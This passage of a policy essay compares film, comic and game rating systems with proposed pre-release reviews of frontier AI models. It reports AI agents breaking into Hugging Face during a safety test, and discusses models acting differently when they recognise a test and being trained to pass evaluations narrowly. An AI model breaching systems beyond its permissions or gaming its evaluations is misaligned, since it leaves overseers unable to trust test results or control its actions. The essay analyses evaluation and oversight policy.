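A few fixed rules narrow the raters' discretion. Any drug use requires at least a PG-13, as does a single use of the F-word as an expletive. A second use, or one use in a sexual sense, requires an R. The raters can still choose PG-13 in these cases by a two-thirds vote if they believe most parents would accept the word in that context.

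A survey can check a standard of this kind, which is an unusual advantage. CARA paid the research firm PSB Insights to run an online survey in November 2025 of 1,502 parents with children aged 5 to 16. CARA's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports that 91% found the ratings helpful and 83% agreed that they were accurate, though more agreed "somewhat" than "strongly". For films they had seen in the past year, 85% said the ratings had been appropriate, and most of the rest thought that some had been too soft.

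These are good figures, but there are reasons to discount them a little. The organisation whose work was being judged paid for the survey. The sample included only families in which both parent and child had watched a film in the previous six months, so it left out parents who distrust films enough to avoid them. The firm also showed respondents the association's own explanation of the ratings. Most importantly, "accurate" here means that parents had a favourable impression. Asking them to watch a film and rate it without knowing its official rating would have been a much better test.

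The survey's more specific questions come closer to such a test, and CARA does worse on them. Only 43% of parents thought PG-13 was suitable for a film containing the F-word. CARA allows one use at that level, and its guide says that a PG-13 film may have "possibly one or two more". Only 24% would accept the S-word in a PG film, though the guide permits it occasionally. Parents also rated imaginary films on a 100-point scale, with PG-13 starting at 37. A film with a bare backside and nothing else objectionable averaged 46, well into PG-13, although the guide treats such brief nudity as typical of PG.

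In all three cases CARA is more lenient than the parents it is supposed to follow. Its defenders could fairly reply that people are stricter about a word on a questionnaire than about the same word in a film they are enjoying, and that the same parents were mostly content with the ratings of films they had seen. I expect this explains part of the gap.

 

CARA deserves credit for publishing these answers. However, its press release, *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (Motion Picture Association, 2026), breaks down satisfaction by region but does not mention the F-word.

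### Games and apps

A game can last a hundred hours, compared with about two for a film, and two players may see quite different things in it, so the ESRB does not try to see everything. ESRB's *Ratings Process* describes the procedure for boxed games. The publisher fills in a questionnaire about content such as violence, sex and gambling, and sends a video of typical play that must include the most extreme content. At least three raters watch the video and recommend a rating. The ESRB then confirms the recommendation, sometimes after comparing it with the ratings of similar games. A publisher that dislikes the result can change the game and start again. According to the Allard School of Law's summary of a documentary about the ESRB, a rating usually takes 45 minutes.

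The publisher chooses the footage, which is an obvious weakness. The ESRB play-tests some games after release and can fine a publisher up to $1 million for leaving something out. The system also relies on the publisher knowing what is in its own game, which it normally does because its staff wrote the dialogue and created the images.

Most downloadable games and apps go through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), the group of national rating bodies that the ESRB helped found. A developer who wants to sell an app through a participating store answers a questionnaire, often in a few minutes. Software then applies each country's standards to the answers and issues all the ratings at once. The service is free for developers because the stores pay for it. IARC's *FAQs* state that no rating authority reviews the product before release. Rating authorities monitor the results and correct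 mistakes later.

People probably could not do this work. The coalition's system has rated more than 19 million games and apps, according to IARC. If three raters each spent 45 minutes on every product, the work would take about 43 million hours, or more than 20,000 people working full time for a year. By comparison, the ESRB assigned just over 6,500 ratings to boxed and downloadable console games in 2025, according to its *Rating Category Breakdown* (2026). A single panel rating two or three films a day could finish CARA's 563 films in roughly one working year.

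The questionnaire makes rating much faster, but the rating is only as accurate as the developer's answers. This tradeoff is reasonable for apps because a store can correct a wrong rating within hours of finding it, and the harm in the meantime is that some children will have seen something unsuitable.

Judging frontier models by questionnaire would be unnecessary, because a handful of companies release a small number of them each year and a reviewing body could spend weeks on each. It would also work badly, because an AI developer does not know its product as well as a game publisher does. A model's abilities emerge from training rather than being written in one by one, so the developer has to test for them like everyone else.

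### The review of AI models in 2026

The federal government's procedure for reviewing models comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* traces the policy change to Anthropic's Mythos, first released in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two systems with strong hacking abilities.

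The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests and a voluntary access arrangement. The tests would measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary arrangement, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would also help choose those partners, and it may see a model well before the public does.

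A model cannot fail the procedure. A high score brings it into the scheme, but the order attaches no further consequence to the score and expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. The scheme is also limited to cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that could not hack but was very good at designing pathogens.

The tests are also secret, unlike the film-rating rules. A producer can read CARA's rules and plan a film around them, and a parent can read the guide and object to it. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but outsiders can't find out how demanding the tests are or whether officials apply them evenly, so the public has to take the results on trust. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a published list of the hacking tasks a model can perform could help criminals.

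The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order came with no new money. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

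In practice the government has sometimes gone further than the order. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The report does not name the model, but Axios reported restrictions on Fable and Mythos, so it was presumably one of those. That review and the one that held back GPT-5.6's public launch both affected releases, which the order's voluntary scheme need not do. But the companies seem to have had less procedural protection than CARA gives film producers, with no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and nowhere to appeal.

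The tests that Hassabis proposes would cover much more than hacking. They would also check that a model produces reasoning people can read, which would let reviewers examine more than its final answers.

### Watching a film and sampling a model

CARA's raters see all of a film when they watch it. They may disagree about how shocking a scene is, but they know whether the scene is there. An AI model, however, can respond to an unlimited number of requests, and reviewers see only its responses to the ones they try.

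A model can pass many tests and still fail often after release. Suppose a model is meant to refuse to help with cyberattacks but wrongly helps in some fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than 5% when p is at least about 3/n. So after 1,000 clean tests, reviewers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model then received a million such requests, it might still help with up to about 3,000 of them. The number could be higher still, because this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real requests, while attackers look for wording that gets the model to help.

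Dangerous abilities are even harder to measure, because testers need to find the most a model can do when somebody uses it well. They have to draw the ability out with good instructions, suitable software tools and enough time, which researchers call elicitation. A successful break-in to a test network proves that the model is capable of it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Tests of ability therefore give much better grounds for holding a model back than for clearing it.

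Reviewers of AI models also have to be careful about what they tell the developer. CARA's senior rater can explain exactly which scenes earned a film its R, and the producer can remove the offending content by cutting them. But an AI developer that learns exactly which questions its model got wrong can train the model on those questions. The model may then pass while remaining just as dangerous on similar questions that weren't on the test. Hassabis's plan includes hidden tests for this reason. They keep the results meaningful, but they give a developer whose model fails less information for fixing it.

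A film rating is a prediction about parents' opinions, so ordinary parents are qualified to make it and a poll can correct it. But whether an AI model can shut down a hospital's network is a question of fact, and a panel of sensible people could agree unanimously that it can't and be wrong.

### The state of the measurements

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue in a Council on Foreign Relations essay that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both agencies that the June order relies on. They give three main reasons.

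Benchmarks saturate, meaning that models improve until nearly all of them score close to full marks and the results no longer distinguish them. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help with this, but they would make results from different quarters harder to compare. If one model passes in March and another fails in June, the second developer will say that the June test was harder.

Testers also do not report how uncertain their results are. For example, a rule might require special safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 56% on 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%, so the test has not shown whether that rate is above or below 60%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 tasks, and realistic hacking tasks are expensive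 to write and run.

Finally, a certificate describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their models. CARA can insist that every copy of a film match the version its raters saw. A similar rule for AI would either require a new review for each update or stop developers from fixing faults quickly.

According to the essay, reviewers may also lack the access they need. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. People who can test these models well are scarce and increasingly work for the companies that build them, so an AI body can't recruit its reviewers from the general public. The essay also argues that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

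They recommend that a standards body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than wait or certify that a model passed a particular test on a particular day. They also want the body to say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

The first recommendation makes the body's work more manageable, because an auditor can establish whether a company tests its models thoroughly and monitors them after release. But a company could do both conscientiously and still build a model too dangerous to sell, and somebody would then have to decide what to do about it. The second recommendation is honest, but it would cause trouble for any body that could block a release, because a developer that stood to lose months of sales would use the word "provisional" to dispute a failing result.

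## Why a verdict binds: control of distribution

A developer that disputes a failing result could also ignore it and release the model anyway. Film studios and comic book publishers were formally free to do the same, but they rarely did while a few companies controlled distribution and refused to carry unapproved products. Reviewers kept issuing verdicts after producers found other ways to reach customers, but producers could then ignore those verdicts and still sell their products.

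### The studios' cinemas

From 1934, a film association member that released a film without a seal risked the $25,000 fine, but losing access to the other members' cinemas mattered much more. Five studios (Paramount, Twentieth Century Fox, Warner Brothers, RKO and Loew's, the parent of MGM) owned 70% of the first-run cinemas in the major cities, according to Piepenburg, and their cinema chains agreed to show only approved films. Other cinemas chose films largely by how well those films had done in the first-run cinemas, so a film the big chains turned down was likely to do badly everywhere.

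The five studios also depended on one another. If they had split that 70% equally, each would have owned 14%. A studio that broke ranks could have shown its film in its own cinemas and tried the 30% that the five did not own, but it would have lost the 56% that belonged to the other four. No studio could have profited from expensive films that way for long. Real holdings were uneven and tended to lie in different regions, which if anything made each studio need its rivals' screens more.

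By 1948 the Production Code office oversaw 95% of American films. Between 1935 and 1945 it rejected outright only 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions, and it later approved 13 of those. Producers sent in their scripts early and cut what the office disliked, so most of its influence came before any formal decision. If an AI body had a similarly low rejection rate, outsiders couldn't tell from the rate alone whether developers were fixing their models beforehand or the body was approving everything.

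### Paramount, Burstyn and the end of the Code

The US government broke up this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with the Code. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court found that the studios had conspired to fix ticket prices and had discriminated against small cinemas. Under the settlements and court orders that followed, the five studios had all sold or spun off their cinemas by 1959. The new owners had no films of their own to protect. They were losing customers to television and the studios were making fewer films, so the owners had good reason to book anything that would fill seats.

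In 1952 the Supreme Court gave distributors less reason to want a seal. New York had revoked the licence of *The Miracle*, a short Italian film, because it considered the film sacrilegious. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* the Court reversed its 1915 position and held that the First Amendment protects films. The ruling restrained only governments, so private cinemas could still refuse any film. But a seal had also helped films get past state censors, and distributors needed that help less once they could fight the censors in court.

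Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* tested the seal the following year. The Code office refused it a seal, mainly because the characters discussed seduction so lightly. United Artists, a studio that had never owned cinemas, released the film anyway. It cost about $400,000 and brought in $3.5 million in rentals, the distributor's share of ticket sales. Even if United Artists had owed the original $25,000 fine, it would have been less than 1% of the rentals.

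In 1955 Preminger and United Artists released another film without the association's approval, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, in which Frank Sinatra played a heroin addict. The film was a success, Sinatra received an Oscar nomination, and United Artists resigned from the association over its refusal to approve the film. The association relaxed its rule on drugs a year later. *Some Like It Hot*, also released without approval, was among the biggest hits of 1959.

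Members of the association eventually found ways to defy the Code themselves. In 1966 MGM released *Blowup*, which had failed to get a seal, through a subsidiary that had not joined the association. According to the Motion Picture Association of America's own history, that film and the negotiations over the language in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* convinced Jack Valenti, the association's new head, that the Code no longer worked. He replaced it with age ratings in November 1968.

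The loss of the cinemas was only part of the reason for the switch. Audiences were also changing, and Valenti cited the growing independence of filmmakers. The Code lasted twenty years after the Paramount ruling, so many producers and cinemas evidently still found a seal useful. But Preminger's films showed the rest of the industry that a popular film could now reach enough screens to make money without one, which had been close to impossible in 1940.

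### Comics wholesalers and specialist shops

Comic book publishers never owned the newsstands and drugstores that sold their comics, so the Comics Code depended on the wholesalers who delivered comics to those shops along with newspapers and magazines. William Gaines soon dropped his horror and crime titles and started new ones without the Code's seal, but wholesalers refused them, and he had to submit to the Code. Shortly afterward, he gave up comic books to concentrate on *Mad*, which by then was a magazine and outside the Code.

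The wholesalers made exceptions. Dell, which published the Disney comics, never used the seal and had no trouble getting its titles onto newsstands, because wholesalers mostly wanted to avoid angry parents and Disney comics didn't anger them. Marvel similarly relied on its standing in 1971, when the reviewers objected to an anti-drug story in *The Amazing Spider-Man*. It published three issues without the seal, and they sold well.

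Specialist comic shops did more lasting damage to the Code. In the 1970s a dealer named Phil Seuling began supplying them directly from the publishers. The shops got better prices in exchange for giving up the right to return unsold copies, and many of their customers were adults who did not care about the seal. By the late 1980s these shops were the big publishers' main outlet. When the Code's reviewers rejected an issue of *Swamp Thing* in 1984, DC Comics kept publishing the series without a seal, and in 1986 it released *Watchmen* and *The Dark Knight Returns* without one.

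Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001 and set up its own ratings. Bongo Comics stopped using the Code in 2010, and DC and Archie, the last two publishers still using it, announced their departures within a day of each other in January 2011. By then the seal served little purpose. Archie had been printing it on comics it hadn't submitted to anyone, and advertisers had mostly stopped considering it.

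The film industry lost control of distribution through a lawsuit, whereas comics publishers helped build the sales channel that made their own seal unnecessary. Publishers found they could sell comics without the Comics Code's approval, so nobody had to campaign against the Code.

### When shops treat a label as a ban

The film association introduced NC-17 in 1990 because pornographers had taken over the old X rating, which the association had never registered as a trademark. The new rating did not help much, because some cinemas would not show NC-17 films, some newspapers would not advertise them, and some video chains would not stock them. Studios commonly required directors by contract to deliver a film that could get an R or milder rating.

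*Showgirls* (1995) was the one serious attempt at a wide NC-17 release. It earned about $20 million in American cinemas, less than half its reported cost, but it also had terrible reviews, so it is weak evidence about the rating's effect. A study that Piepenburg cites found that films rated G, PG or PG-13 earned an average of $67 million between 2000 and 2011, against $34 million for those rated R or NC-17. But nearly all the films in the second group were rated R, and films made for adults may draw smaller audiences whatever their rating. Studios' behavior is better evidence, because they rarely attempt a wide NC-17 release and would not keep cutting films to avoid the rating if it did no harm.

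Producers could also go without a rating. Piepenburg, relying on a 1981 newspaper article, writes that members of the cinema owners' association, who ran about 85% of cinemas, would not show unrated films. The rule can't have been that strict in practice, because George Romero had released *Dawn of the Dead* unrated a few years earlier and it did well.

DVDs offered an easier way around the rating. The association requires its members to have films rated for cinemas but not for disc. In the 2000s studios often cut a comedy to get an R in cinemas, then sold an "unrated" disc with the missing scenes restored. Some shops that refused NC-17 films stocked these discs, even though the restored scenes might have earned an NC-17. The rating had become a marketing tool. Still, many DVD producers wanted one, and CARA rated a record 940 films in 2003, during the DVD boom.

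Control is tighter for video games because a console will run only software its maker has approved. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo require an ESRB rating for boxed games in North America and have not allowed games with the ESRB's harshest rating, Adults Only. Most large retailers won't stock those games either. In 2007 the ESRB gave this rating to *Manhunt 2*, a very violent game planned for Sony and Nintendo consoles. Its publisher suspended the release, toned down the killings and got a Mature rating. Two years later the publisher sold the uncut version for personal computers, with the Adults Only rating.

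Nobody has that kind of control over a personal computer. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, does not require an ESRB rating, and in 2018 it announced it would accept almost anything legal. But in 2025 it removed a number of sexual games under pressure from payment companies. Control over distribution can therefore come from unexpected places, including companies with no connection to the rating body.

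### Who could refuse an AI model

An AI body would need something comparable to the cinemas or the consoles. Several groups of companies could refuse to deal with an unapproved model.

| Point of control | Main holders | What they could refuse | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia; Google, for the chips it designs | New chips for a developer | Nvidia's chief executive publicly opposed an earlier plan for an AI regulator |
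| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The computing power to run a model | Google is helping to plan SAFA; Amazon publishes an open-weight model of its own |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Phone apps that use the model | Both require age ratings, which do not measure dangerous abilities |
| Business customers | Thousands of companies and public agencies | Contracts | Each sets its own purchasing rules |
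| Insurers | Large commercial insurers and reinsurers | Liability cover | Some have sought to exclude AI claims in general |

None of them appears to have promised to reject a model that SAFA has not approved. They could hardly have done so before SAFA exists, but none of the planned functions that 李 lists concerns distribution, so the planners may not have asked for such a promise.

Withholding chips is a poor way to stop a particular release. Nvidia sells a chip long before the developer has trained the model that will run on it, and the developer can then use the chip for years. Nvidia could threaten to withhold the next delivery, but that would punish the developer's whole business for one model. Nvidia is also unlikely to volunteer, since according to 李, the White House's plan for a public-private regulator stalled because two people publicly opposed it: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen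 Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

App stores are easier to enforce a verdict through, but they would stop the wrong people. If a store refused a model, it would inconvenience someone who chats with that model on a phone, while a programmer or a criminal could still reach it through a website or a direct connection.

Business customers and insurers could be more useful, though their influence would build slowly. If banks and hospitals began asking suppliers for a SAFA certificate, a developer without one would lose a good part of its revenue. Each customer could decide this on its own, so no one would have to organise a boycott. Insurers could make cover conditional on a certificate, much as American fire insurers supported safety testing of electrical goods a century ago. Both groups would need a certificate that distinguished between models, but the insurers that have tried to exclude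 AI claims so far have mostly treated all AI alike.

The cloud providers come closest to the old cinema chains. A developer needs very large data centres to serve a frontier model to millions of people, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's supply. They also have a stake in the products. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Google makes its own models. Google alone has a frontier model, a cloud business, an app store and a role in planning the standards body, which is more than any studio had in 1934.

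Common ownership does not guarantee that cloud providers would refuse anything. A studio's cinema that turned down a rival's unsealed film had another film to show that night, often one of the studio's own. A cloud provider that turned away a large AI developer would lose years of rent and part of the value of its investment. Its contract would also have to allow the refusal, and an agreement among competing providers to refuse could raise antitrust problems.

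The AI developers also depend on one another less than the studios did. In the earlier example, a studio that broke with the others kept 14% of the first-run screens. OpenAI sells directly to its own customers and would keep nearly all of them if Google and Anthropic disapproved of a release. Anthropic is more exposed because it rents computing power from Google. A workable seal would probably have to create that kind of dependence deliberately. Each developer could sign contracts allowing its cloud providers to suspend service to a model released without a certificate. The developers would have to sign these contracts before they had a rejected model to defend.

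### Companies outside the body

Even if the three founders bound themselves, they would still have to worry about competitors that had not, including, at first, Meta and most open-source developers. Chinese companies also have no obvious reason to join.

At the moment the founders are in a strong position. In October, *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported the latest scores on the group's general index of AI ability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 169, and the other models it named close behind, at 166 to 168, also came from the three companies. A customer who wanted the best model had to get it from one of them. While this lasts, a joint decision to hold back a dangerous model would keep it from the public almost as effectively as the five studios could suppress a film.

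A SAFA verdict may not bind members for long. If SAFA held up its members' models for three months, an outside company with a slightly weaker model could sell it to their impatient customers and spend the revenue on a better one. United Artists had a popular film and no cinemas to lose, and one or two such films were enough to show that a seal was optional. A single successful release by an AI company outside SAFA could do similar damage, especially if nothing visibly went wrong afterwards, because members would question why they were still waiting.

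### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they no longer need a distributor, and the developer can't recall it. They still need hardware to run it, and the largest models require expensive servers, so cloud providers could refuse to run them for customers. But an organised criminal group or a foreign government could buy or rent the machines elsewhere, so a seal for open-weight models would have to work before the weights are published.

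How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding, for each open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

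The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch in 2025.

The ability to break into computers matters more to a release decision than general ability does, and the gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider there. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. The top open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.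 The comparison also predates the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have changed since.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a slightly smaller gap of four to seven months with an earlier set of models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Given these figures, a refusal could have only a limited effect. Suppose a closed model with worrying hacking abilities is ready today, and an open-weight model of equal ability will appear in 200 days. If a standards body holds the closed model back for 90 days and then clears it, the public will have it for 110 days before the open-weight model arrives. If the body holds it back for more than 200 days, the open-weight model will be the first with those abilities that most people can use. The hold might also slow the open-weight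 developers, some of whom train their models on the answers of closed models, but nobody knows by how much.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable if somebody uses the time. Hospitals and software companies could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. If the model sat unused, the delay would mostly postpone the problem.

The lag in ability also understates how useful an open-weight model is to a criminal, who needs a model that can help and won't refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's October leader. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible weapons uses. An attacker might get more out of it than out of a stronger closed model that kept refusing. A body that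 could restrain only closed models might therefore delay the models with better safeguards.

### Models at work inside the developer

The Production Code office could safely ignore a film until the studio wanted to show it, because an unseen film could not corrupt anyone. But a developer may use an AI model internally for months before the public hears of it. The model can write software, run experiments and use the company's computers, so a dangerous one can do harm inside the company.

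*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, attributes several recent safety incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to 李, a group of OpenAI's agents broke in during a safety test. No release decision would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model.

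Axios's sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources were anonymous, and some may have been trying to influence an internal argument. But stronger internal models clearly exist, since an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented in November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models, which would put open-weight developers further behind the true frontier than his figures show.

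Staff at the two companies have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The developer would still be running its most dangerous models, and perhaps relying on them more heavily to recover the cost of training, even though keeping them off the market would look like success to a release body. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

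Internal use also makes a refusal less costly. A studio whose film could not be shown lost nearly everything it had spent. An AI developer whose model failed review could still use it to write code and help design the next model, and could sell some of the results. One idea under discussion is for companies to keep their best models to themselves and offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics that draw on them. If a standards body's rules covered only the release of models, a developer could earn money from a failed model without technically breaking those rules.

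SAFA plans to support tests before deployment, but it hasn't specified what counts as deployment. If it means sale to customers, the tests could come months after the riskiest period had begun. A stricter definition would require a review before the developer gave a model access to the internet or to large parts of its own network. Outside companies could do little to enforce such a rule. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using, but it can't easily tell whether a model is serving the public or the developer's own researchers. To check how a model is used internally, SAFA would need the developer's permission or a law requiring the developer to give it access.

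## Whether members get easier treatment

A standards body that depends on its members for access to their laboratories and money to pay its staff has reasons to go easy on them. CARA is a good test of this because it belongs to the big studios' trade association but also rates films by independent companies. If it favours its owners, a big studio's film should get a milder rating than a similar film from an independent.

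### Similar films, different ratings

Independent companies may get more R ratings just because they make more films for adults, so counting ratings can't show whether members get easier treatment. In *The Ratings Game*, Waguespack and Sorenson (2011) accounted for content by using numerical scores from Kids-in-Mind, an independent website for parents that scores the sex, violence and swearing in films. They compared films with similar scores and checked whether CARA's ratings still varied with who had made or distributed the film.

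At a given level of content, films from the association's members got more lenient ratings than films from independent distributors. So did films by producers and directors who were central figures in the industry. Directors who had made R-rated films before got harsher ratings than other directors for the same content.

The size of the advantage is less clear. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*, the sample contained 2,404 films, and big-studio films on the border between PG-13 and R were 26% less likely to get the R. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010) quotes Sorenson as saying that a film with a moderate amount of sex and violence, such as one with a Kids-in-Mind score of 12, "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent distributed it, which would make the studio film 50% less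 likely to get one. Perhaps the two figures describe different parts of the scale, since the gap should be widest in the middle and disappear for films that are obviously mild or brutal. The 26% figure is safer to rely on.

A milder rating is worth money. In the sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more at the box office than R-rated films. Suppose an R-rated film earns 100 and a milder one earns 176. Suppose also that a borderline independent film has a 60% chance of being rated R.

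| Distributor | Chance of an R | Expected revenue | Advantage over the independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 130.4 | |
| Major studio, half as likely to get an R | 30% | 153.2 | 17% |
| Major studio, 26% less likely to get an R | 44% | 142.3 | 9% |

These percentages are probably too high, because the 76% is a raw difference between two groups of films, not the effect of the rating. Milder films include most of the expensive family and superhero films, which open in more cinemas, so cutting a bleak drama to get a PG-13 would not raise its revenue by 76%. If the rating's true effect were half as large, the studio's advantage would be about 10% in the first case and 5% in the second.

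The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap. Powerful studios and filmmakers may influence the raters. Raters may also see a scene more kindly when the filmmaker or studio has a good reputation. Or they may typecast filmmakers, expecting a director's next film to resemble the last one. Typecasting fits the harsher treatment of directors who have made R-rated films, which influence would not explain. Influence fits the members' advantage better, but a famous studio's reputation could produce the same pattern.

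Similar films could also end up with different ratings without any favouritism by the raters. A big studio has put hundreds of films through CARA and knows what each rating allows. It can remove a second F-word and keep everything else, which barely changes the Kids-in-Mind score but may change the rating. An independent company with a film for adults may accept an R because its audience doesn't mind.

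The magazine's example is weak. It contrasts *Lost in Translation*, an "indie" love story that got an R, with *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy that got a PG-13 though Sorenson considered it equally risqué. But Focus Features, which distributed *Lost in Translation*, belonged to Universal, also a member of the association. The evidence for favouritism is the pattern across thousands of films, and pairs like this one add little.

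The gap costs independent filmmakers money whatever its cause, but the cause matters for an AI body because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Making testers more independent would reduce members' influence. Hiding the developer's name would reduce the effect of reputation. This is easier with AI than with film, because a tester can remove the name from a model's answers before someone else grades them, while film raters can't avoid seeing the stars. Neither remedy would help if members simply knew the tests better. A developer could then train its model to score just below a danger threshold, and the model would pass fairly despite being almost as dangerous as one that failed.

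### Who appoints the raters and who hears appeals

Under the rules of the Motion Picture Association, the studios' lobbying group, members take no part in rating individual films. But the association's head appoints CARA's chair, with the agreement of the president of the cinema owners' association. The chair picks the senior raters, and the ordinary raters serve at the chair's discretion.

The fees are probably a weaker source of influence. They rise with the film's cost and the distributor's yearly income, so the largest studios pay the most per film. But CARA collects fees on hundreds of films a year, and a studio that dislikes a rating can't take its business to another board. Independents have little more choice. Law Journal Newsletters' *The Art of Appealing MPAA Film Ratings* notes that companies outside the association, such as Lionsgate, regularly submit their films because unrated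 ones are hard to market and distribute.

CARA's main safeguards are keeping its raters anonymous and barring them from other ties to the entertainment industry, but the anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether the raters have such ties.

The appeals board has no such ban, and people from the film business fill most of its seats. Article IV of the rules sets out who may sit on it. Each company or organisation gets only one vote per appeal, however many representatives attend. The figures below are maximums and assume six member studios. The Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) listed six.

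| Group | Seats | Votes at one appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The MPA and its member studios | 19 | 7 |
| The cinema owners' association and eight of its members | 25 | 9 |
| Independent producers and distributors, and their trade association | 9 | 5 |
| Organisations outside the film business | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 61 | 25 |

Overturning a rating takes two-thirds of the votes, or 17 if everyone attends. The studios and cinemas together have 16, so they would then need at least one outside vote. But the board can hear an appeal with nine members present, as long as three come from the studio side and three from the cinema side, and no outsider has to attend.

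Some of the appeals procedure is quite careful. Those who hear an appeal must withdraw if their company has an interest in the film, and they vote by secret ballot, which makes it hard for two studios to trade favours. They may overturn a rating only if it was "clearly erroneous", and the producer may not argue that the rating will hurt ticket sales.

Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal its CARA rating, and only for the next milder one. A parents' group or competitor that thinks the rating is too lenient cannot request a harsher one. If an AI body used the same rule, developers could appeal when it wrongly failed their models, but no one could challenge its decision to pass a model that should have failed.

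Appeals are too rare to explain the gap that Waguespack and Sorenson found. Figures in a CARA (2024) press release suggest that producers usually appeal under 1% of ratings, so the appeals board could change very few even if every appeal succeeded. In 2022 the board split evenly on the horror film *Infinity Pool*, which kept its NC-17, according to CARA's website. In 2017 the board overturned the R for *The 15:17 to Paris*, a Warner Brothers film by Clint Eastwood. *Infinity Pool* had an independent distributor, so the two outcomes fit the pattern of favouritism, but two films are weak evidence. Any regular advantage for members must come mostly from the first rating, or from conversations before it.

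### The 2006 documentary and the 2007 changes

Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006) brought these complaints to a wide audience. Dick hired private investigators to identify the raters and found some had only grown-up children, although the association had described them as parents of younger ones. Until then, the public knew only the chair's name, Joan Graves. The Los Angeles Times' *This editorial is not yet rated* summarised the other charges. A former rater said the raters got no guidelines or training, and several filmmakers said the board was harder on sex, especially gay sex, than on extreme violence.

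The documentary's best evidence on favouritism comes from Matt Stone, co-creator of *South Park*. When he and his partner submitted an independent comedy, *Orgazmo*, the board gave it an NC-17 and would not tell them which scenes were responsible. When they later made the *South Park* film for Paramount, they got detailed notes on what to cut. If this was typical, it would explain much of the statistical gap, since a studio that knows exactly what to remove can keep more of everything else. But Dick interviewed people who had quarrelled with the board, and filmmakers happy with their ratings had less reason to appear.

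CARA gave the documentary itself an NC-17, and Dick released it unrated. The film included many of the explicit scenes it discussed, so the rating is not good evidence of revenge.

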